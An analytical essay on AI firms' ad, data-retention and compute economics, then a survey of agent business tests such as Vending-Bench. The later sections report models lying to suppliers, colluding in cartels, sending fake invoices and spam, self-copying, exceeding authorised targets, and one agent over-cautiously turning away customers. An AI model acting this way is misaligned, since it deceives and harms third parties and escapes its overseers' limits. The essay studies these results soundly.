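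The forecast for 2030 assumes 2.75 billion weekly users and about $36 a year in ad revenue from each. ChatGPT now has more than a billion, so ad revenue of $3 billion a year is less than $3 each. OpenAI would therefore have to raise its ad revenue per user at least twelvefold. It could achieve some of this increase by showing more ads, but charging more for each one will probably require better predictions. If OpenAI tries to meet the forecast, it will have a strong reason to collect more data about purchases and to encourage people to leave personalisation on.

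There is little public evidence that the ads cause sales. OpenAI cites an online shop that earned three times what it spent on ads over 28 days, but OpenAI chose the example, and some of the shop's customers might have bought anyway.

### Meta, Google and Anthropic

Meta gave users less choice. In October 2025 it announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose ads and posts on Facebook and Instagram. The change took effect in December, and people could avoid it only by not using the assistant. Meta excluded some subjects, such as health and religion, and didn't apply the change in the European Union, the UK or South Korea. Meta already had plenty of first-party data for its ad system, and chats added a new kind, which fits Zuboff's argument about scope. How much chats improve Meta's forecasts depends on how often people tell the assistant something Meta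 couldn't already infer from their clicks.

Google started putting ads in the AI-written answers of its search engine in October 2024 and expanded them during 2025. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs its main AI lab, said Google had no plans for ads in Gemini, its separate assistant. Google could wait because search ads already funded its research. OpenAI was losing money and had no such business, so it was in much the same position as Google in 2000, when impatient investors pushed the founders towards ads.

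Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its assistant, Claude, would stay free of ads. It argued that advertising would give Anthropic reasons to do things other than help the user, such as prolonging conversations. It also ran Super Bowl commercials that SiliconANGLE described as "ridiculing its rival". Anthropic earned most of its revenue from businesses, so refusing ads cost it less than it would have cost OpenAI. Apple similarly lost less by blocking third-party cookies than Google would have.

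### Keeping chats and training on them

Anthropic wanted more data even though it had no ads. Until August 2025, it generally deleted consumers' chats within 30 days and didn't use them to train its models. It then asked users to let it train on new chats, in a window where the switch was already on. It now keeps chats for up to five years if the user agrees, and still applies the 30-day rule if the user refuses. Anthropic said it needed the longer period because models take years to develop and longer records would help it detect misuse.

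OpenAI trains on consumers' chats unless they opt out. It keeps chats until the user deletes them and then generally removes them within 30 days. It makes exceptions for legal and security reasons, and for chats that it has already separated from the user's account for training. In September 2025, Google began improving its services with a sample of the files people upload to Gemini, unless they turn this off.

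These changes favour longer storage and wider use, but companies don't always want to keep everything. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*. OpenAI fought the order, and the duty to keep new chats ended that September. Its objection is some evidence that it valued users' trust more than keeping every record, although it also had a legal interest in limiting what the newspaper could search.

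### What another conversation adds

A company can learn from conversations what people ask for and sometimes whether the answer helped, such as when a user presses a thumbs-up button or asks the same thing again. A model can learn a great deal from surprisingly few of these records. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained a language model to do what users asked. Contractors wrote example answers or ranked the model's own answers for some tens of thousands of requests, many of them from real customers. People then preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights to those of a model more than a hundred times as large that hadn't been trained this way.

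In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues found that a model learned to answer well from only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. In a separate test, they gave a smaller model up to 16 times as many similar examples, and its answers did not improve. These results are old, and companies now train assistants to do much harder things, but they suggest that once a company has a hundred million ordinary chats, another one adds very little as training material.

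Companies can also replace chats with other data. For mathematics and programming, a model can attempt problems whose answers a computer can check, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed with its R1 model in 2025. Models can write practice conversations for other models. In medicine or law, companies pay experts to write problems and grade the answers. If 100,000 expert-written examples cost $100 each, the total is $10 million. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, or about $10 million every two hours.

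Training on more user feedback can make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Users had given better ratings to answers that pleased them, and OpenAI later said that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was one likely cause of the problem.

Experts and synthetic data are poor substitutes for user records when a company needs to know what its own users are doing now. The company behind the coding tool Cursor said in September 2025 that it was retraining its suggestion model every few hours on which suggestions programmers accepted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. Accepting a line of code is a clearer signal than a thumbs-up for a friendly answer. The records have to be recent because the model learns from reactions to its own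 latest suggestions. As with search logs, this requires a steady supply of new records more than a large archive.

A company can also use a person's chat history to improve its answers to that person alone, which Hagiu and Wright call within-user learning. For example, if ChatGPT has a record that someone is vegetarian, it can give that person better recipes without changing its answers to others. This gives the company a reason to keep at least part of each user's history for as long as they use the service, but the useful facts may fit on a page.

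### What Character.AI fetched

Character.AI, a service where people chatted with invented characters, provides a rare market price for an assistant business and its data. Investors once valued it at more than $1 billion. It faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, and announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In early December the company said a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The sale includes user data, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

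If the sale included 10 million adult accounts, the buyer paid about $3.20 for each, and that price also covered the software and the brand. Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license the company's technology and hire its founders and some of its researchers. The contrast suggests that the people who could build such a model were worth far more than users' conversations with it.

However, the price is a poor measure of what chats are worth to a company that collects its own. Forty-two state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats, so a buyer might have expected to be sued for training on them. Role-play with invented characters is also less useful for training a general assistant than requests for help with work. And bankrupt companies rarely get good prices. But a large AI company that thought the conversations were worth $100 million, even after allowing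 for the legal risk, could easily have outbid everyone.

### Ads, subscriptions and the demand for data

OpenAI trained on consumers' chats long before it sold ads, and Anthropic began training on consumers' chats while it sold no ads. So the demand for training data doesn't depend on advertising. A company that earns its money from subscriptions needs a model good enough for people to keep paying, and real conversations help improve the model.

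Subscriptions also lead to some tracking. OpenAI shares a little information about its users with selected partners so it can advertise its paid plans to those users on other companies' websites and apps.

Ads create a demand for data that subscriptions don't create on the same scale. OpenAI's two European policies are the best comparison because they cover the same company and mostly the same product, less than three months apart. When OpenAI prepared to show ads in Europe, it added people's ad history, interests and purchases from advertisers to the information it might collect. Selling subscriptions had not required these records. The policies describe what OpenAI may do, not how much data it holds.

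Advertising also depends more than training on keeping data linked to a person. OpenAI can train on a chat after removing the user's name, but to use last week's chat to choose today's ad, it has to connect both to the same account. In that respect, ads put more pressure on privacy, even if a company collects less text for advertising than for training.

Selling to businesses gives AI companies a reason to train on less data. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' content by default, because many firms wouldn't buy the service otherwise. Those customers' documents and code would probably be more useful for training than most casual chats, so this is good evidence for Morozov's view that companies give up data when something else is more profitable.

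### Why more use needs more chips

An ad click model produces one number for each ad, while the language model behind an AI assistant writes its answer in small pieces, usually parts of words. Each piece takes about two arithmetic operations for every weight in use, so a 500-piece answer from a model using 100 billion weights takes about 100 trillion operations. A company whose model had stopped improving would still need about twice as many chips to answer twice as many questions. Saturation therefore limits the demand for compute to improve predictions, but not to serve customers.

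Subscriptions and ads give a company different reasons to serve more answers. Suppose an answer costs the company 1 cent. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and asks for 500 answers costs it $5, but one who asks for 3,000 costs it $30. The company wants the heavier user to stay subscribed, but it loses money on each extra question, so it sets limits or charges heavy users more.

With ads, each additional answer can bring in revenue. The winning bicycle shop paid $2.50 a click and had a 2% chance of a click, so each showing of its ad earned 5 cents on average. If OpenAI shows such an ad below one answer in four, it earns an average of 1.25 cents an answer, slightly more than the answer costs. It should then want people to ask more questions and buy the chips needed to answer them. If each answer cost 2 cents, OpenAI would lose money on the average question and want people to ask fewer.

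OpenAI's treatment of free users fits this reasoning. Those who turn off ads get fewer messages and lose access to some expensive tools, such as image generation. If they reach the limit, OpenAI may offer to turn the ads back on. But OpenAI says it doesn't optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT, so it may not pursue extra use as far as that reasoning would justify.

Better ad data can also increase the demand for chips. If purchase records raise average revenue per answer from 0.8 to 1.25 cents, answers that used to lose money become profitable, and OpenAI can afford to give free users more of them. This effect must be small at present. Even at $3 billion a year, ads are only about 6% of OpenAI's annual revenue rate of roughly $50 billion, so subscriptions and business customers account for far more of its demand for compute. Businesses that pay by usage create the most direct demand,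 because each extra request brings in more revenue. Subscribers also expect better models, which take more compute to train and often more to produce each answer.

### Revenue and compute at OpenAI

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, published figures in January 2026 that seem to tie revenue closely to compute. eWeek's *OpenAI's Revenue Rises Via Compute Expansion* (2026) reports that annual revenue grew from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, while the electrical power available to OpenAI's chips rose from 0.2 gigawatts to 0.6 and then to about 1.9. Revenue per gigawatt was therefore about $10 billion in both 2023 and 2025.

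Two years of growth in a new market is too short a record to separate cause from effect, so it doesn't show that each further gigawatt will bring OpenAI another $10 billion. A shortage of chips may well have held back sales, in which case more chips would have raised revenue. But OpenAI was also able to spend more on chips because sales were growing and investors were willing to lend it money or buy its shares. The capacity also includes chips for training, which earn nothing until the new model attracts customers.

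OpenAI's results in autumn 2026 are a better test of whether revenue follows compute. The company ended November with about the same annual revenue rate as two months earlier, around 20% below its own expectations, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report that Forlini cites. In *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, Landymore (2026) writes that existing customers hadn't increased their spending and that insiders mainly blamed the poor reception of the GPT-6.2 model. Neither problem is a lack of chips. Two months is a short period, and the rate had grown by 50% in the quarter before, but this shows that revenue doesn't follow compute automatically.

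OpenAI is spending well beyond its income. It projected revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, so if it also uses up $45 billion in cash, it will spend roughly $2.30 for every dollar of revenue. Its purchases therefore depend on what investors believe about future revenue as well as on what the next chip would earn now. This isn't evidence that OpenAI wants compute more than profit, because its managers expect the spending to pay off later.

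### Three trillion dollars of commitments

The largest technology companies are making the same bet with more money of their own. By late October 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and some items unrelated to AI. It also includes leases of up to 30 years, so it isn't comparable with one year's revenue. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined total of up to about $740 billion in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025.

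These companies want the chips for several businesses. Amazon and Microsoft rent much of their capacity to other firms, including AI companies. Part of the demand for their data centres therefore comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, and it would shrink if those two raised less money or sold less than they hoped. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12% on 4 December after the report about OpenAI's revenue, although bad news about the chipmaker Nvidia was also affecting the market.

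Cash already constrains some of these companies. The building boom pushed both Alphabet's and Meta's free cash flow below zero. Both have large profits and can borrow, so negative cash flow slows them less than it would slow OpenAI, which has had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target. Forlini reports that OpenAI still has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at its present rate of spending.

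Electricity takes longer to arrange than money. Another threefold increase like those of 2024 and 2025 would take OpenAI to almost 6 gigawatts, about the output of six large nuclear reactors. Chips were still scarce in mid-2026, as the high offers for Meta's capacity suggest, but a power shortage can leave even scarce chips unused, which would look like stockpiling from outside. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company might have chips sitting in inventory because it lacked buildings with power to run them.

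## Tests of AI agents told to make money

Two science-fiction writers have compared companies like Meta and OpenAI to AI. In a December 2017 talk, *Dude, You Broke the Future!*, Charles Stross described corporations as old, slow AIs that pursue profit as single-mindedly as an imagined machine pursues paperclips. Ted Chiang made a similar comparison that month in a BuzzFeed News essay. Elon Musk had warned of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. Chiang thought technologists found this easy to imagine because their own companies pursued growth in the same way and didn't reward anyone for asking whether it was a good idea.

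The comparison with companies is less helpful for predicting what an AI agent would do. DoubleClick and Oracle both gave up data that earned too little, so companies are poor examples of unlimited acquisition. Their restraint also depended on conditions that an agent with the same goal may not face.

| What limited companies | Example | Whether it limits an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Budgets | OpenAI had trouble completing a funding round | Yes, if the agent has its own account, but often someone else pays for its compute |
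| Prices | Meta found GEM too expensive to run for every ad | Only if the cost counts against the agent's goal |
| Owners and managers | Meta delayed its decision on chips for 2028 | Only if someone checks, and an agent can do a lot between checks |
| Law | Oracle ended its data services in Europe | The fine falls on the operator, so it matters to the agent only through its instructions or training |
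| Rivals | Meta had to compete with other buyers for chips | Yes, though agents that can email one another may fix prices instead of competing |

Unlike a company, an agent can use only the tools its operator provides, and its developer may have trained it to refuse some profitable actions.

### Predicting and acting

Training a model only to predict well, as with Google's click model, creates no particular pressure toward acquiring more data. The model's forecasts affect which data Google collects later, because they help decide which ads people see. But training doesn't reward the model for bringing in useful examples.

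Data become worth acquiring when software chooses actions and is rewarded for their results. Suppose an ad system has one ad with a known click rate of 2%, and a new ad whose rate is equally likely to be 1% or 2.8%. The new ad's expected rate is 1.9%, so showing it 1,000 times instead of the old ad loses one click on average. But those showings reveal the new ad's true rate. If it is 2.8%, the system gains 8 clicks per thousand showings from then on, and if it is 1%, the system goes back to the old ad. The test therefore gains an average of 4 clicks per thousand later showings, so it produces a net gain if there are more than 250 of them.

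A system that maximises clicks should run this test if it expects another 100,000 showings, but not if it expects only 200. Once it has the answer, it gains nothing by testing the same ad again. So even an agent that seeks data can have a stopping point, which depends on how long it expects to operate and how much it still has to learn.

### A simulated vending machine

Several companies have tested what language models do when they run a business, can buy things, and are told to make money. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, built the best-known simulation. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) presents it partly as a test of whether models can acquire capital, which many scenarios of dangerous AI require. Two of the early models usually made a profit, but every model had runs that failed badly, for instance because it forgot orders or misread delivery schedules.

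In *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version of Andon Labs' test, the agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to run one vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. The agent is told that it will be judged "solely on your bank account balance" at the end. An agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days, so it has to trade.

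The table combines the leaderboard with Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which examines how the agents earned their money.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games against rivals |
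| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected cartels |

Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or had clearly made up a figure. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79, then told a new supplier that the results were its previous distributor's prices.

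Lying evidently wasn't necessary for a high score, since GPT-6 Astra earned the most without it. The balances come from runs without competitors, so cartels can't explain why Claude Opus 5 earned more than Opus 5.5. But honesty may reduce some models' earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 deceived people less than earlier Claude models and earned less, though other differences between the models could explain the lower earnings.

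In a separate version called the Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. According to TechFeed, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two, and Kimi K3 broke one.

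Claude Opus 5 also started a wholesale business without being asked, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a similar plan by another Claude model, which wrote that it could lock a competitor into a "dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". These are the closest examples in the simulation to seeking power as an instrumental goal, because the agents tried to gain control over other sellers in order to earn more.

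Claude Opus 5.5 had the same goal and similar opportunities, but it considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. As Thorstad argued about agents in general, a model's other values can stop it from doing something that would serve its goal. So knowing that an agent was told to make money isn't enough to predict whether it will try to control its competitors.

### Compute inside and outside the simulation

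The agent in Vending-Bench 2 has little opportunity to accumulate data or chips, but it uses compute whenever it writes. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a third-party summary, the agent's instructions set a price of $100 per million output tokens (a token is usually part of a word). At that price, another 1,000 tokens of reasoning about an order cost 10 cents. That reasoning is worthwhile if it saves 5 cents a can on 100 cans, or $5, but the next 1,000 tokens may save nothing. The final balance doesn't show whether the agent stopped reasoning at the right point.

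The real cost of running the models is a better guide to what extra compute is worth. Andon Labs paid $104 in fees for a simulated year with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. Astra earned $1,087 more, which would have covered the additional $706 in fees if the simulated dollars were real. But the difference in earnings is about as large as the uncertainty in Astra's score, so the true difference could easily be too small to cover the additional fees. The operator, not the agent, chooses which model to run.

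### Real shops

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). The shop lost money, partly because the model bought many metal cubes and priced them below cost. Its instructions, quoted by Willison in *Project Vend*, gave the storage limits for each product and told it not to order much more than that, so the shop's stock levels are poor evidence of how much an unrestricted agent would buy.

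In the second phase, Anthropic gave the agent better tools, including software for keeping track of customers, and largely eliminated the weeks in which it lost money. Anthropic also expanded the business to New York and London, because employees in its other offices felt left out. Since the agent didn't make that decision, the expansion isn't an example of an agent acquiring more resources, even though it happened as the business became profitable.

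The clearest case of an agent buying more than its business needed comes from a café in Stockholm. Andon Labs gave an agent called Mona, which used Google's Gemini model, a budget of about $21,000 and told it to run the café, which had only a handful of employees, at a profit. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that weren't used in any dish.

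Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought the agent had forgotten its earlier orders, although its buying looks like stockpiling. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and the records of old purchases had dropped out of that text. If she is right, better record-keeping should stop the excess buying, whereas an agent that wanted resources for their own sake would keep buying even with perfect records.

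In November 2026 the café still wasn't profitable. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café usually had fewer than ten purchases a day, and that on many of those days Mona's tokens cost as much as the café took in, or more. A normal café owner would have switched to a cheaper model or managed without one, but Andon Labs is running an experiment, so it has a reason to keep paying for compute that loses money.

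### Agents with money and few instructions

Bottleneck Labs, which also tests agents, gave one much more freedom to use compute. In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent had 24 hours, unlimited tokens and instructions to grow a small phone app as much as possible. It spent most of the day looking for ways to reach customers. It took in 320.7 million tokens and gained five users but no new revenue. Since its tokens were free, it had no financial reason to stop when the search was going badly.

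The company then gave seven models $300 each, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None of them earned anything, according to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done, a clear case of breaking rules for money. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers and sent them spam.

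Most of the agents also chose to sleep for more than half of the time, and one slept for over 40 hours straight. Together they spent only about $360 of their $2,100 on purchases. Running the models cost about $2,800, more than all the money the agents had received. This behavior doesn't look like an open-ended attempt to acquire resources. But the agents were also bad at business, and an agent that can't think of a profitable purchase will leave money unspent even if it is trying to acquire as much as it can.

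Andon Labs ran a larger test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, starting on 30 November 2026. Three models each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business, and ran them for 77 hours. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), the agents could advertise and create other agents, but they couldn't send unsolicited messages to potential customers. All 15 businesses lost money, even without counting the cost of compute.

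GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it lost the least, an average of $89 per business, though it sold nothing. It spent an average of $65 on advertising and kept most of its money. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but spent much more on advertising and lost an average of $203 per business. Gemini 4 Neon made the other sale and lost $256 per business.

According to Andon Labs, quoted by Faisal, Astra had calculated that "doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". If so, this is a good example of a profit goal leading an agent to acquire less. Caution also seems to have mattered, because Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service and turned away customers it could have served. The rules also meant that inactivity cost Astra little, whereas in the simulated vending business, the daily fee would eventually bankrupt an agent that behaved this way.

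### Measuring resource-seeking directly

In a business test, it is hard to distinguish an agent with no tendency to seek more resources from one that lacks the ability to get them. Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, tested for this tendency more directly by asking models whether they would like things such as more money or power. Larger models more often gave answers that expressed a desire for resources. But a model can learn to write such answers from stories about AI without ever acting on them.

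In *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?*, Pan and colleagues (2023) had agents play 134 text-based adventure games and recorded how often the agents gained power, including wealth, or harmed other characters. They compared the agents with a player that chose at random. This control matters because even a random player will take some of the many chances to get rich in a game about a treasure hunt. They found some conflict between scoring points and behaving ethically, but instructions to act morally reduced the harmful behaviour.

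*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He and colleagues, 2025) gave models tasks designed to reveal instrumental goals. In one case, a model told to make money tried to copy itself without being asked. Hoscilowicz (2026) used the same set of tasks in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, but ended the instructions with a sentence that either encouraged or discouraged instrumental behaviour. One version of the Qwen3 model showed such behaviour in 82% of tasks when it was encouraged and 3% when it was discouraged.

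Neither percentage measures how often the model would seek resources without the extra sentence. But the large difference between them suggests that the wording of an agent's instructions can matter more than its goal. If so, a single rate of resource-seeking for a model means little unless researchers also report how much the rate changes with the prompt.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025) varied the supply of resources instead. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, they put agents in a simulated world where agents died if they ran out of energy, but didn't tell them to survive. When energy was plentiful, agents often shared it, but when it was extremely scarce, the strongest models attacked others for it more than 80% of the time. This is evidence that agents may take resources they need without being told to, but weaker evidence that they would keep accumulating once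 they had enough.

Breaking limits to finish a task is a related problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which models faced difficult or impossible tasks. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The test measured whether models stayed within their permissions, not how much compute or data they would try to acquire. At least one agent has diverted computing power for its own use during training, but that doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

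### Small budgets and short deadlines

The business tests give agents little reason to invest in data or compute. A $400 computer that added $2 a day to an agent's profits would take 200 days to pay for itself, so buying it would make sense early in a simulated year but would lose money in a 77-hour test. The Vending-Bench instructions also exclude unrealised profits from the score, so an agent should stop making long-term investments as the year ends. An agent that expected to operate for ten years would have much more reason to acquire data and compute.

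A small market creates a similar problem. One vending machine can serve only a limited number of customers, and forecasting soda sales slightly better won't earn enough to pay for a data centre. An agent running a large ad platform could gain far more from the same improvement in its forecasts, so its stopping point might be thousands of times higher.

Agents may also behave differently if they suspect that nobody real will be hurt. Claude Opus 5's agreements with other vending machines had no real victims. According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs argues that the lack of victims isn't much comfort, because nobody has established that models can reliably distinguish a simulation from a real business. The fake invoices in Bottleneck Labs' test, however, went to real people.

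Finally, the results could soon be out of date, because the best score on Vending-Bench 2 has been rising by about $822 a month. An operator can easily limit what a money-losing agent acquires, since the agent has to stop when its budget runs out, but a profitable agent can buy more compute with its earnings. An experiment with $300 and a three-day deadline can't show whether such an agent would stop buying more.
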